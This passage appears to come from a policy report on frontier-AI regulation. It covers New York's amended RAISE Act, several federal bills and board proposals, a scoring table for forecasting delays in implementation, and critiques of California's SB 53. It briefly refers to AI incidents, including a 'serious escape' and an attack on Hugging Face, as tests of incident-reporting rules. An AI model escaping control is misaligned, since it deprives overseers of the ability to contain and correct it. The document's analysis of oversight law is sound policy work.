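New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, having already agreed with legislators to change it. On signing it, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted the thresholds and much of the text of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Like Colorado's act, New York's was weakened and postponed before any company had to obey it, though its main duties survived.

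Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes two important differences between the RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Under the RAISE Act, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, which can write rules and add reporting requirements.

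New York could therefore, in principle, close a gap like the one in California's reporting duty without another vote of the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services can write rules only to accept federal standards in place of the state's own. But New York has to staff an office, and the companies' duties begin on 1 January 2027 whether or not the office is ready. The office's first public report is not due until January 2028, so any trouble in setting it up could stay hidden for a year. Illinois's frontier-model law also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

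### Proposals in Congress

Congress had enacted no frontier-model law by early December 2026, but its members had drafted several. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad draft that also covers workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity.

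A bipartisan bill would require frontier developers to undergo audits by private bodies licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, and to pay $1 million for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics called the auditing regime aggressive. It would also be slow to start, because the centre has to decide what makes an auditor competent and license some before audits can begin.

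In July the same two members' work produced a tighter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo (2026), *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its tiers. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual independent audit. A third tier covers "very large" developers. The government would gain an emergency power, and the override of state law would narrow to three specific functions.

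The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats, almost word for word, the exclusions in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Copying makes it easier for companies to obey both laws. But a federal law that also copied California's definition of an incident would repeat the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

Senators went further after the summer's incidents. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing a bill that insiders considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Days later Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That month, Americans for Responsible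 Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than any federal law.

Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board the same month. Schatz wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

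Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period could start without a regulator once a statute defined "much stronger", but the evaluators would need the expertise that governments find hardest to hire. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), so the plan would face opposition from someone close to the president.

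### Scoring four examples

The earlier cases suggest a way to forecast delay. Each feature in the next table gets 0 if it is unlikely to cause delay, 1 if it may, and 2 if it probably will. The scores are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Feature | SB 53 | EU duties on general-purpose models | Colorado's 2024 act | Schatz and Warner's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
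| Number of mandates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Dependence on later rules or standards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Number of bodies that must act | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lack of funding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Likely legal challenge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 to 9 |

Neither SB 53 nor Colorado's act came with new funding, but California's attorney general has a handful of companies to watch, while Colorado's would have had thousands. The EU's duties for general-purpose models needed a code of practice, which arrived ten weeks late but before the duties took effect. The board's range is wide because it would need few rules if it only investigated accidents but many if it set binding standards. Either way, someone has to appoint its members and Congress has to fund it.

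With a total of 3 or less, the main duties should start on their date or within three months of it. With a total of 4 to 6, supporting documents will probably be months late, and the main duties will start on time only if the law has a fallback such as the EU's code. With a total of 7 or more, legislators or a court will more likely than not postpone the main duties by at least six months or remove them. By this measure, a Schatz and Warner board that only investigated would be late with some of its work, and one that had to write rules would miss its start date.

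The scale fits SB 53, the EU duties and Colorado's act, but that is weak evidence because their outcomes were known before anyone scored them. Other laws test it better. South Korea's AI Basic Act scores 4 or 5 and started on time, with suspended fines as its fallback. New York City's hiring law scores only 3, which implies a punctual start, but it began six months late because employers could not comply until one department had finished its rules. This suggests checking the highest individual score before the total, since a single 2 can delay a law whatever its total.

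With that correction, the forecasts for the next two years are these:

- New York's RAISE Act, which scores about 4 with no 2s, has roughly a 90% chance of starting on 1 January 2027 as planned.
- California's Department of Technology has about a 60% chance of delivering its advice on definitions by the same day. US agencies meet fewer than half of their statutory deadlines, but a report is easier to finish than a rule.
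- If Congress creates a new AI safety board in 2027, the chance that it issues a binding rule or a formal finding within two years is about one in four. California's privacy agency took 28 months from the vote that created it to its first rules. Brazil's regulator had no directors until 27 months after its statute, and India's has no members after 39.

Results that differ from these predictions would show which part of the reasoning is wrong. If a federal board had staff and published a decision within a year, new bodies would be less of an obstacle than the privacy cases suggest, perhaps because alarm about AI speeds up appointments. If New York postponed the RAISE Act again without a lawsuit or a federal override, low scores would offer little protection against delay. Colorado's 2026 act is a harder test of the scale because it has little money, compulsory rules and a court order against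 enforcement. If the state is enforcing it normally by next summer, the scale overstates the effect of all three.

### On time, but for what?

A narrow law can be implemented on time because it demands little, and SB 53 could be criticised on this ground. According to its findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours the narrow approach, warns that the regular risk summaries will become a formality unless the state analyses them.

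SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, since it punishes a developer that breaks its own framework. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if certain dangers approached. Nobody has shown that SB 53 caused this. The law does require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can see when a company weakens its commitments.

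Knowing when a law will take effect is little help in predicting how well it will protect people. A fairer test for SB 53 would be whether a company that causes a serious escape reports it to the state before the victim or a journalist finds out. SB 53 failed that test in its first year because of its definitions, which any law could get wrong.

AI may also change faster than any agency can write rules. Less than ten months passed between Newsom's signature and the attack on Hugging Face, while an average federal rulemaking takes one to two years. This is most serious for bills that bind no one until an agency writes rules, such as those that rely on licensed auditors. It is less serious for SB 53, because a company can revise its framework in weeks. The American Enterprise Institute argues for starting with transparency for the same reason. The parts of SB 53 that the legislature fixed in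 the text are harder to update. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new compute threshold, and the definition of an incident is not on the list of terms it must review. New York gave its office rulemaking power, so it can catch up sooner if it uses that power.

Litigation or a federal override may matter more than any feature in the table. Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the state's new act because of a lawsuit over the old one, and three of the year's federal drafts would displace state law to some degree. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Even a one-in-four chance that Congress overrides SB 53 in the next two years would threaten the law more than anything in its design.

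An override could also create the delay that the state laws avoided. If the three-year override in the Great American AI Act began on enactment, but federal audits had to wait for the government to write standards and license auditors, neither the states nor the federal government would be checking the laboratories as intended in the meantime. At the usual pace of rulemaking, that gap would last one to two years. Congress could prevent it by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement starts.
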